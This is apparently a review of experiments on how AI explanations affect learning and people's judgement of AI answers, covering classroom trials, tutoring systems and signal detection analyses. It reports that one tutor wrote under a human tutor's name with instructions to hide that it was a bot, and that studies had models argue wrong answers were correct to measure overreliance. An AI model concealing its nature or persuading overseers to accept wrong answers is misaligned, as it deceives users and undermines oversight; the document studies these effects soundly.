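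Experiments in which people use a chatbot freely are harder to interpret because each person asks for different things. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which students learned to code, some with access to a language model and some without. The researchers preregistered two opposite predictions, that access would help and that it would harm. Access had no significant average effect in either experiment.

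The average may combine two opposite effects. Students who had the model do some of the work for them, for example by generating solutions to exercises, covered more topics but understood each one less well. Those who asked it for explanations understood the topics better but didn't cover more of them. In the first experiment, students couldn't copy and paste to or from the model, which made it less convenient for solving exercises. In the second, they could.

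These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the students chose how to use the model. Students who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with, so the difference might have appeared without a model. Lehmann and colleagues also found that access to the model tended to help students who already knew more and harm those who knew less.

In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained one group of students in a four-week statistics programme at the University of Tehran to ask a model for reasoning and step-by-step hints instead of answers. The training changed what students asked for, and students who followed this approach tended to do better on quizzes taken without AI. But the analysis covered only 37 students, and the researchers moved four of the original participants between groups according to how they had actually used the model. The comparison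 therefore has much the same weakness as the one by Lehmann and colleagues.

In another experiment, reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 university students, mostly in engineering, to teach themselves about language models for at least three hours a day over three days. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use anything except language models, including textbooks, videos, online articles and other people. The ChatGPT group scored higher on average in an exam at the end, which students took with one page of notes.

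The gains varied a lot, and some students gained little or did worse. Skill at writing prompts and checking the answers, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, predicted who would benefit, but grades and prior knowledge did not.

Two features of the design may have favoured ChatGPT. The exam was about language models, so students who spent nine hours using one could see its strengths and limitations firsthand. Some beginners in the ChatGPT group also received a map of the topics, an extra hour of study each day, or permission to work together. Unless these students were analysed separately, their extra help could have raised the group's average. An experiment on a subject such as geology, with the same aids for both groups, would give a fairer comparison.

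### How much the comparison group explains

The table arranges these experiments by what the comparison group had. It leaves out the conditions that added tutoring or self-explanation.

| Comparison group had | Experiment | Effect of AI help on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Steinbach and colleagues | Higher with correct feedback, and with feedback that was always wrong |
| Correct answer, which shows little of the method | Kumar and colleagues | Higher |
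| Correct equation, which shows most of the method | Asher and colleagues | No reliable difference |
| The same passage to reread | Klopukh | No difference overall |
| No access to a language model while learning to code | Lehmann and colleagues | No average difference |
| Any resource except a language model | Anand and Idan | Higher, but very uneven |

In the first four rows, the benefit shrinks as the comparison group gets more of the information in the explanation. This pattern fits the idea that AI explanations teach mainly by supplying missing information, since a learner who already has the correct equation or the original passage is missing less. On this reading, the experiments by Kumar and Asher don't contradict each other, even though both used "the correct answer" as their comparison.

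The last two rows fit the pattern less well. The students in Anand and Idan's comparison group could find any fact they needed, yet they learned less. Part of the advantage might come from speed, because a chatbot can answer a specific question in seconds, while a student searching the web has to find a suitable page first. The special features of the design might also explain it. The pattern is only a hypothesis, because there are so few experiments and they used different materials, learners and tests.

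None of these experiments compared a group given an AI's explanation of a problem with a group given a good teacher's explanation of it. Lehmann and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which students preferred explanations written by people to those written by language models. But preference is a poor guide to learning, as the ratings in Asher's experiment illustrate.

### Making the learner do more of the work

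The fourth group in the experiment by Asher and colleagues had to correct their own mistakes. The AI tutor had the answer but was told to withhold it and ask guiding questions. One person wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500 for the yard with the gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the person correctly wrote 2*x* + 2*y*. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the person removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the person found the right equation.

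With the tutor's help, people corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64 percent). On the harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than people who had received written explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result. But the *p*-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and tutoring made no difference on two other test questions that covered related skills.

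The tutored group also spent longer on the practice session, an average of 13.3 minutes compared with about 7 minutes for the others. Those who received written explanations might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. The people who corrected more of their errors also learned more, but they may have been better at mathematics already.

People tutored by the AI found the session less frustrating and felt better prepared for the test. In the Harvard physics experiment, by contrast, students learned more from active classes but felt they had learned less. The AI tutor may have avoided this effect because most people eventually solved the problem, whereas students who get stuck before a lecturer explains the solution mainly remember being stuck.

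Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions that asked more of the user. One prompted people to explain back what they had understood, another raised alternative views and quizzed people on them, and the third gave hints. The 85 participants, mostly students, used the chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins, in random order. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered a question that a researcher graded.

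On the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Users who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower (4.32) but scored higher (2.36). On the puzzle, users of the ordinary chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, and the hint group scored more than one standard deviation higher.

The title overstates the evidence. The four groups' scores differed significantly on the puzzle but not on the concept task. Self-ratings differed by a third of a point, but it is unclear whether that difference is reliable, because the statistics listed for them largely repeat those for the graded scores. The ordinary chatbot also gave long, complete answers, while the other versions kept theirs to a paragraph or two and offered summaries and quizzes. The shorter answers or the quizzes could account for part of the difference. Still, the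 low puzzle scores after using the ordinary chatbot are a reason to doubt that a complete answer is the best way to teach someone to solve a problem.

Self-explanation improved learning in many experiments before language models existed, but learners often got no feedback on what they wrote. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to give that feedback. Ninety-two adults practised calculus for an hour. After solving each problem, one group wrote out the reasoning behind the answer, and the model marked it as wrong, partly right or right and suggested improvements. A second group picked the right explanation from three options. A third group went on to the next problem without explaining.

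| Group | Problems completed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 58.9 | 75.2% | 84.6% |
| Picked an explanation | 43.8 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Wrote an explanation, with AI feedback | 16.9 | 76.0% | 85.2% |

The group that wrote explanations completed fewer than a third as many problems as the group that didn't, but did as well on ordinary questions. Everyone had the same amount of time, so this is a fairer test than comparing a long tutoring session with a short explanation.

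The researchers also set transfer problems that lacked a necessary piece of information. Learners had to decide whether a function has a single well-defined slope at a point without knowing the slope on one side. The correct answer was that they couldn't tell. On these problems, people who had practised writing explanations wrote better ones than the group that hadn't, by 11.9 percentage points. They also chose the right answer more often, by 9.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

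These results don't show that writing explanations improves people's explanations but not their answers. The two estimates are close, and each test had only two such problems, so the measure of correct answers is very noisy. The improvement in explanations might also be smaller than it seems. A language model graded them on the same kind of scale it had used for feedback during practice, so people may have learned partly what earned high grades. In a pilot study, though, the model's grades agreed fairly well with human graders' grades.

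In another experiment, reported in *Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues taught engineering and computer-science students how wind turbines work. One group read an 18-page document, another discussed the subject with a chatbot, and a third did a short self-explanation task before using the chatbot. The third group did worse than both of the others on transfer questions, especially students who had known little about the subject. The researchers had hoped that the task would reduce overconfidence, but overconfidence hardly differed between the groups, which is some evidence against the idea that a chatbot's fluent answers always inflate it.

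Timing may explain why the results differ. The calculus students explained a problem they had just solved, and the model corrected them immediately. A student who knows nothing about wind turbines has little to explain and may settle on a wrong account before the chatbot can correct it. Kumar's participants benefited from trying first, but they worked on a specific problem and then saw the right answer. Beginners may therefore learn more if they attempt something they can partly do and are corrected soon afterwards. This is a guess from three experiments that differ in many other ways, and Lepennetier and colleagues did not test a group that explained after using the chatbot.

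An explanation can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given and states why they differ. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such explanations improved people's decision-making without reducing its accuracy. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' own study, people who used the version that raised alternative views scored about one point higher on the four-point puzzle than those who used the ordinary chatbot, although this difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They answered only about a third of the quiz questions that this version offered them.

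The personalized explanations in the fencing experiment were also contrastive, since they showed people how their equation differed from the correct one, but they did not measurably improve learning. Those people also saw a general explanation and the correct equation, which may already have made the difference clear.

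## Classroom trials and tutoring systems in use

Most of the laboratory experiments lasted an hour or two. In a school, students may use an AI tutor for weeks, their practice often counts towards a grade, and they can skip the explanations. Researchers have run field trials under these conditions, but they usually test a complete system, which may provide answers, hints, extra practice and help from a human tutor as well as explanations.

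### Answers and hints in Turkish mathematics classes

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which PNAS published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes each attended four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice ones.

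The researchers assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some had only textbooks and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat with GPT-4 instructed to act as a tutor for the current problem. The rest had "GPT Tutor", whose instructions added a correct solution, a list of common student mistakes from the school's teachers, and a rule to give hints but never the full solution.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
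|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The two GPT rows add the estimated effects to the textbook group's average.) The widely quoted 17 percent fall in exam scores is relative to the textbook group's average. The absolute fall was 5.4 percentage points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 10 points.

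In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers looked for the cause. The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers put this question to GPT-4, it was right only 51 percent of the time, and most of its errors were in the reasoning. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, but there was no clear sign of this. Arithmetic mistakes also lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning mistakes, although students who read the working should have caught more of the arithmetic ones. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many students just copied the answers. A current model would make far fewer errors on these problems, but students could copy from it just as easily.

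This result does not necessarily contradict the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which people learned from GPT-4's explanations. Kumar's comparison group saw only the correct answers, whereas the Turkish one had to work through the problems. The Turkish students' practice scores also counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy.

Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or tried an answer of their own. They did no better on the exam than the textbook group, though they believed they had done significantly better. The estimate is precise enough to make a gain of more than about two percentage points unlikely. Students with GPT Base did not think they had done worse or learned less. Because GPT Tutor's instructions both included the correct solutions and required it to withhold answers, the trial can't show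 which change prevented the harm.

### A supervised tutor in UK schools

In the Turkish trial, nobody checked GPT-4's messages before students read them. The LearnLM Team at Google and the learning platform Eedi (2025) tested LearnLM, a model that Google adapted for teaching, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. LearnLM drafted each message, and experienced teachers working as online tutors approved, edited or replaced it before students read it.

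The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15, who used Eedi in their mathematics lessons. Eedi's short study units consist of multiple-choice questions on one topic. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received help. For 91 randomly chosen students, the help was a hint Eedi had prepared for that wrong answer. The other 74 got a text chat, and each time the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM had instructions to ask guiding questions without giving the answer.

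The students then retried the same question. If they were wrong again, they got up to two attempts at a new question on the topic. The first question of the next unit was a better test of learning. It covered a related topic, and the students answered it without help on the same day.

| Help after a mistake | Correct on retry | Correct on any later question in the unit | Correct on first question of next unit (95% interval) |
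|---|---|---|---|
| Static hint | 65% | 87% | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) |
| Human tutor | 91% | 95% | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93% | 95% | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |
| None needed | – | – | 69.0% (67.9 to 70.1) |

The intervals are Bayesian credible intervals. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers start with a rough assumption about how large an effect might be and use the data to update it. If their model is sound, the true value has a 95 percent probability of lying inside the interval.

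LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next unit was 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The team calculates a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better, which leaves about one chance in sixteen that it was not. The paper's phrase "a clear advantage" is therefore too strong.

The team's data selection adds some doubt. The analysis of the next unit includes only students who reached it on the same day, which happened after 70 percent of the LearnLM sessions and 75 percent of the sessions with a human alone. If struggling students gave up more often after a LearnLM session, those who continued would make LearnLM look better than it was. In the comparison with static hints, students who canceled a chat got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. This may have added impatient students to that group and lowered its scores.

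The results also depend on the supervision. Tutors sent 74 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. When tutors stepped in, they most often did so to change the pace. For example, LearnLM might keep asking a student to explain a correct answer when the student wanted to move on. Without supervision, more of these students might have disengaged. LearnLM also had the platform's diagnosis of each student's mistake, which an ordinary chatbot would have to work out.

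The students may have tried harder because they thought they were talking to a person. They knew that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM wrote under a tutor's name and had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot.

### Why the group that needed no help is not a control group

The last row of the table covers students who got the first question of the previous unit right and so received no help. The paper first calls them a control group, then uses them as a benchmark. Treating them as a control group would make help look harmful, because they did best on the next unit.

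The students' own answers determined who received help, so the control group wasn't comparable to the group that received it. Students who got no help already knew the earlier topic, and each unit builds on the one before. The team adjusted for past performance, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a generally strong student may still have misunderstood that one topic.

The benchmark is how well students do on the next unit when they have no trouble with the previous one. Students with static hints fell 12.9 percentage points short of it, and those with LearnLM fell 2.8 points short, with an interval from 8.1 below to 2.3 above.

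The researchers did not withhold help from a random selection of students who made mistakes, so the trial can compare tutoring with hints but can't show how much the hints helped compared with no help.

### AI in place of a class or homework

In a 2025 study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in an active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that the tutor roughly doubled learning gains on a test taken straight afterwards. The comparison was demanding because active classes at Harvard had outperformed polished lectures in a 2019 experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues. But students can also go at their own pace with a tutor, so the gain may not have come from better explanations. An immediate test also can't show whether the gain lasted.

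*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) describes a smaller trial with high-school students learning English as a second language. Students who had interactive sessions with GPT-4 instead of ordinary homework improved more in grammar than the others. The trial involved only four classes. GPT-4 also gave immediate feedback, which could have helped even if its explanations were no better than a textbook's.

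### What students did with Khanmigo

Students in these trials usually had little choice about whether to use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low studied what happens when students can choose. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, they randomly selected one or two grades per school to use Khan Academy, a math practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Students in these grades used the platform during their regular remedial sessions for two school years. The other grades continued their remedial work as before, which in most of the schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

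The district tested all students in mathematics each term. Over a school year, being in a selected grade raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range just includes zero. The estimate was higher in the second year (0.08), when students practised more.

Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a larger figure of 0.14 in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy did not design or run the trial. This estimate is for students who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. It assumes that students who left kept no benefit, and it includes the effects of both the practice and the tutor.

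The gain per hour of practice was within the range that an earlier study had found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the practice alone could account for the whole improvement. Message records from the second year make this more plausible. Although 96 percent of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median student did so in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

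| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Little effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

In one of the better exchanges with Khanmigo, a student explained that an angle had to be 60 degrees because all the other options were larger than a right angle. Another student just wanted the answer, because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in trying again. The short replies may show a lack of effort, but Khanmigo's questions often called for them.

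In January 2026 Khan Academy set its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to open automatically with each exercise, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a more structured approach in the same district. They varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. The tutor made students more likely to get their next attempt right, but the gains on a short test a week later were small and uncertain. The most encouraging gains came when students also had to get three answers in a row right, and these were mostly on material they had practised.

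### Trials of a single piece of text

Researchers can test explanations more directly by changing only the text that students see after a mistake. *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) summarises three randomized trials on ASSISTments, a school mathematics platform. Two tested texts that language models had written in advance and people had partly reviewed. These were either step-by-step solutions or short comments on a particular wrong answer. The platform randomly showed students an AI-written text, a teacher's text or nothing.

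In one trial, students who saw AI-written comments were 16 percent more likely to correct their answer than those who saw no comments, and 7 percent more likely to get the next problem right. Across both trials, AI-written texts were better than no text and not reliably different from teachers' texts. The trials involved tens of thousands of students, so a large difference would probably have shown up. They help fill a gap in the laboratory evidence, which did not compare an AI's explanations with a teacher's. The results also fit the idea that AI explanations help mainly by supplying information that the comparison group lacks. But the trials measured success on the next problem, which students reached soon afterwards.

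In the third trial, a language model gave 322 students live feedback on their short written answers. Each student received different kinds of feedback at different times. Only affective feedback, which is aimed at the student's feelings, consistently helped on the next problem and later ones. Short explanations, long explanations and feedback from a model trained on teachers' comments did little for learning or harmed it. Worden and Heffernan suggest that these gave away too much. The researchers compared several kinds of feedback on more than one outcome, so chance could explain part of the pattern. If the pattern holds up, some of the benefit of a tutor's messages comes from encouragement.

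### Chatbot use and exam scores

*When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026) examines how the use of two tools related to exam scores among 148 students in a university discrete mathematics course. One tool was a chatbot that answered questions, and the other commented on proofs students had already written. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on exams, while use of the proof tool was unrelated to exam scores. Those who asked the chatbot directly for solutions scored about half a standard deviation lower.

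The chatbot may have harmed these students, but they may also have used it because they were struggling. Suppose half of a class of 100 finds a course hard and would average 60 on the exam, while the other half would average 80. If 40 of the struggling students use a chatbot and only 10 of the others do, users will average 64 and non-users 76, even if the chatbot has no effect. If it raised every user's score by five points, users would still be seven points behind.

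Chen adjusted for earlier performance and for students' confidence in their ability. This adjustment helps only to the extent that these measures predict who will struggle in this course, and a student who did well in earlier courses may still find proofs difficult. Selection could also explain why the proof tool looked harmless. Students had to write a proof before they could use it, so fewer of those who were completely stuck may have used it.

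Chen acknowledges that the link between chatbot use and exam scores may reflect which students chose to use the chatbot. Comparing students in the same course who got access to the tools earlier with those who got it later is more useful, because it depends less on that choice. Earlier access improved homework scores but not exam scores.

### Separating explanations from the rest of a system

A trial of a complete tutoring system tells a school what it can expect from adopting that system in place of its current teaching. It says much less about the explanations. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, describes a five-month trial in which more than 700 high-school students had the same lectures, course material and AI chatbot. Half of them worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while an algorithm chose the next problem for the rest. Those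 with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam without AI. If the researchers had instead compared the full system with ordinary lessons, they could easily have credited the chatbot's explanations with a gain that came from the choice of problems. (The algorithm also led students to have better conversations with the chatbot, so the explanations may have played some part.)

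A small overall effect can also mean that the explanations are useful but few students read them. Suppose that reading an explanation after a mistake raises the chance of getting the next problem right by 10 percentage points, but students open it after only 17 percent of their mistakes. The average gain across all mistakes would be 1.7 points. A school could reasonably expect little from such a system, even though the explanations help when students read them.

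*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined about 88 studies of AI tutors. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported how learners then performed on a task or test.

Researchers could isolate the effect of explanations by giving all students the same problems, correct answers and encouragement, but showing an explanation after only a random half of their mistakes. This would measure the short-term effect of offering an explanation, whether or not students read it. To measure lasting effects, researchers would need to give some students explanations for a whole term and others none, then test everyone weeks later.

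## Experiments on people judging whether an AI is right

The classroom trials mostly measured what students could do once they no longer had the AI. An overseer, such as an editor checking a claim, has to accept or reject the AI's answer while looking at it, and doesn't need to learn anything lasting from it. In a typical experiment on this task, people judge a series of AI answers, some right and some wrong, while researchers vary the text that comes with each answer.

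### Better judgement or more agreement

An explanation can change an overseer's verdicts in two ways. It may help the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones, as when a written-out calculation shows that someone added the same figure twice. Or it may just make the overseer more likely to judge an answer correct, whether or not it is. Both effects raise the number of right answers the overseer accepts, so that number alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

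Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on tasks such as reading radar screens, separates the two. It starts from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, which is overreliance. The theory assumes that each answer makes an impression of being more or less correct, that right answers make a stronger impression on average, and that the overseer accepts every answer above some threshold. If the impressions made by right and by wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

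$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two bell curves, and is 0 for someone who can't tell at all whether the AI is right. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 for someone who doesn't lean either way and negative for someone who leans towards accepting.

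In an invented example, an overseer works with no explanation, with one that only persuades, and with one that informs.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy if the AI is right half the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Only persuades | 77% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 59% | 73% |
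| Informs | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

The last column shows how an experiment can mislead. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree more will raise their accuracy, and the explanation that only persuades comes out on top. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would score 90 percent. For this reason researchers often make the AI wrong about half the time, and the most informative papers report the two acceptance rates separately. (Leaning towards acceptance can still be sensible with a reliable AI, depending on how much a missed error costs.)

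An explanation can raise *d′* only if it contains something that differs between right and wrong answers and the reader notices it. An explanation that sounds equally good either way can only move the criterion.

### What researchers found before chatbots

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions, about as often as people working alone. The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted phrases in the review or, for test questions, a sentence or two that the researchers had adapted from a preparation book. Each task had about 100 people per group.

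Seeing the AI's answer and score, without an explanation, raised people's accuracy on beer reviews from 82 to 89 percent, which was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone. When an explanation of the AI's choice was added, accuracy was 88 percent. Explanations produced no reliable gain on the other two tasks either.

The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if they were simply agreeing with it more often. But explanations didn't always increase overreliance. On book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes there, and that participants, who learned the right answer after every review, came to discount the AI.

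The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice alongside its first, which did no better than explaining only the first. In another version, the second explanation appeared only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. When researchers wrote the highlights for this version themselves, 70 percent of those judging beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only a confidence score, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

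### Reasoning traces, and arguments for and against

Modern chatbots write their explanations in fluent prose, and many show a reasoning trace or a summary of one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested these with high-school graduates recruited online, 25 in each of five conditions. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

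One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group got a one-sided explanation from a second model, which the researchers told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The last group got a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

The paper reports recall and precision for each group. Recall is the hit rate. Precision, *P*, is the share of accepted answers that were in fact right. Since half of the answers were right, *P* = *H*/(*H* + *F*), and the false-alarm rate follows:

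$$F = H \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The group that saw only the answer had a recall of 0.609 and a precision of 0.533, so the share of wrong answers it accepted was *F* = 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533 = 0.53, or 53 percent. The same calculation gives 58 percent with a one-sided explanation, 55 percent with a trace and 47 percent with a two-sided explanation. Recall rose from 61 percent with the answer alone to 76 percent with a trace. The paper also reports the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by a point or two. The table uses the reported rates and adds *d′* and *c* calculated from them.

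| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results don't support this for traces. Seeing a trace raised the share of right answers people accepted by about 15 percentage points and left the share of wrong answers they accepted about the same. People who saw traces could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations, and both groups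 gave correct verdicts 60 percent of the time. Traces also made people more willing to accept answers in general, while two-sided explanations did not.

The same objection applies to the paper's main measure, false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but it was highest in the group that saw only the answer (47 percent, compared with 41 to 44 percent in the other groups). A footnote attributes the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little.

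All of these differences could be due to chance. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 verdicts, so it is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and a difference between two groups is uncertain by about 14 points. If the verdicts are independent, the rise in right answers accepted with a trace is slightly larger than chance would easily produce. The gain in *d′* of about 0.4 is uncertain by about 0.5 either way. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether traces inform people.

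Regressions in an appendix allow for differences between people and between problems. They compare every group with the two-sided group, so none of them compares a trace with the answer alone, as testing the headline claim would require. Two of the results on people's verdicts are statistically significant. People who saw only the answer were less accurate than the two-sided group (*p* = 0.032), and people who saw one-sided explanations had 1.7 times the two-sided group's odds of accepting a wrong answer (*p* = 0.017). The simple difference in accuracy between the answer-only and two-sided groups is 7 points, with an interval from −3 to 17. The regression's interval is narrower than one would expect from about 190 verdicts per group, so the wider one is safer to rely on.

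The contrast between one-sided and two-sided explanations is therefore suggestive at best, though it has a plausible mechanism. In the paper's example of a correct answer, the case against it lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't point to any in the solution. A reader may notice this. If objections to wrong answers tend to be more specific, seeing both arguments gives readers information that the case in favour alone does not. Palod and colleagues did not test this, and Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from showing both sides, though their explanations were much simpler.

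### When the explanation feels helpful

Before seeing the AI's answer, Palod's participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows how often they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

| | Answer only | One-sided | Summary | Trace | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80% | 77% | 79% | 64% | 62% |
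| Might find it with time | 47% | 61% | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| Couldn't solve it | 47% | 51% | 57% | 59% | 57% |

On problems that people couldn't solve right away, those who saw only the answer judged it no better than chance, while those who also saw an explanation of any kind judged it more accurately. This resembles the learning experiments, where explanations seemed to help most when the comparison group lacked the information in them. People who already knew the solution gained nothing, and a long trace or a list of objections may even have led some of them to abandon a correct verdict. The numbers in that row are small, however.

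After each verdict, people also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations and 57 percent of the traces, although R1 had produced the traces while working out its answer and a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. People accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided explanations, which they also found most helpful.

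People accepted 87 percent of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 36 percent when they didn't, but their verdicts were right less often when they called it helpful (56 percent, compared with 67). Being confused by a trace may therefore have been a useful warning. But people were asked whether the trace was helpful after they gave their verdict, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. With two-sided explanations, people were instead right more often when they found the text helpful (64 percent, compared with 51).

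*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a related experiment in which people read reasoning chains with planted errors. Those who agreed more with the model's verdict, and trusted the model more, found fewer of the errors. These are correlations, and people may have trusted the model more because they missed its errors. People were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers supply an unstated step without realising it. This may also be why some students didn't notice that GPT-4o's comparison of the immune system to a city's police left out how the body recognises an invader.

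### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence about everyday questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta, which the researchers said was a prototype, answered every question, half of them wrongly. Each answer was a single sentence, shown alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

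| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

With a bare answer, people agreed more often when the AI was wrong because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted participants to need the AI, so they kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more natural, and the negative *d′* does not measure how well people judge AI answers in general.

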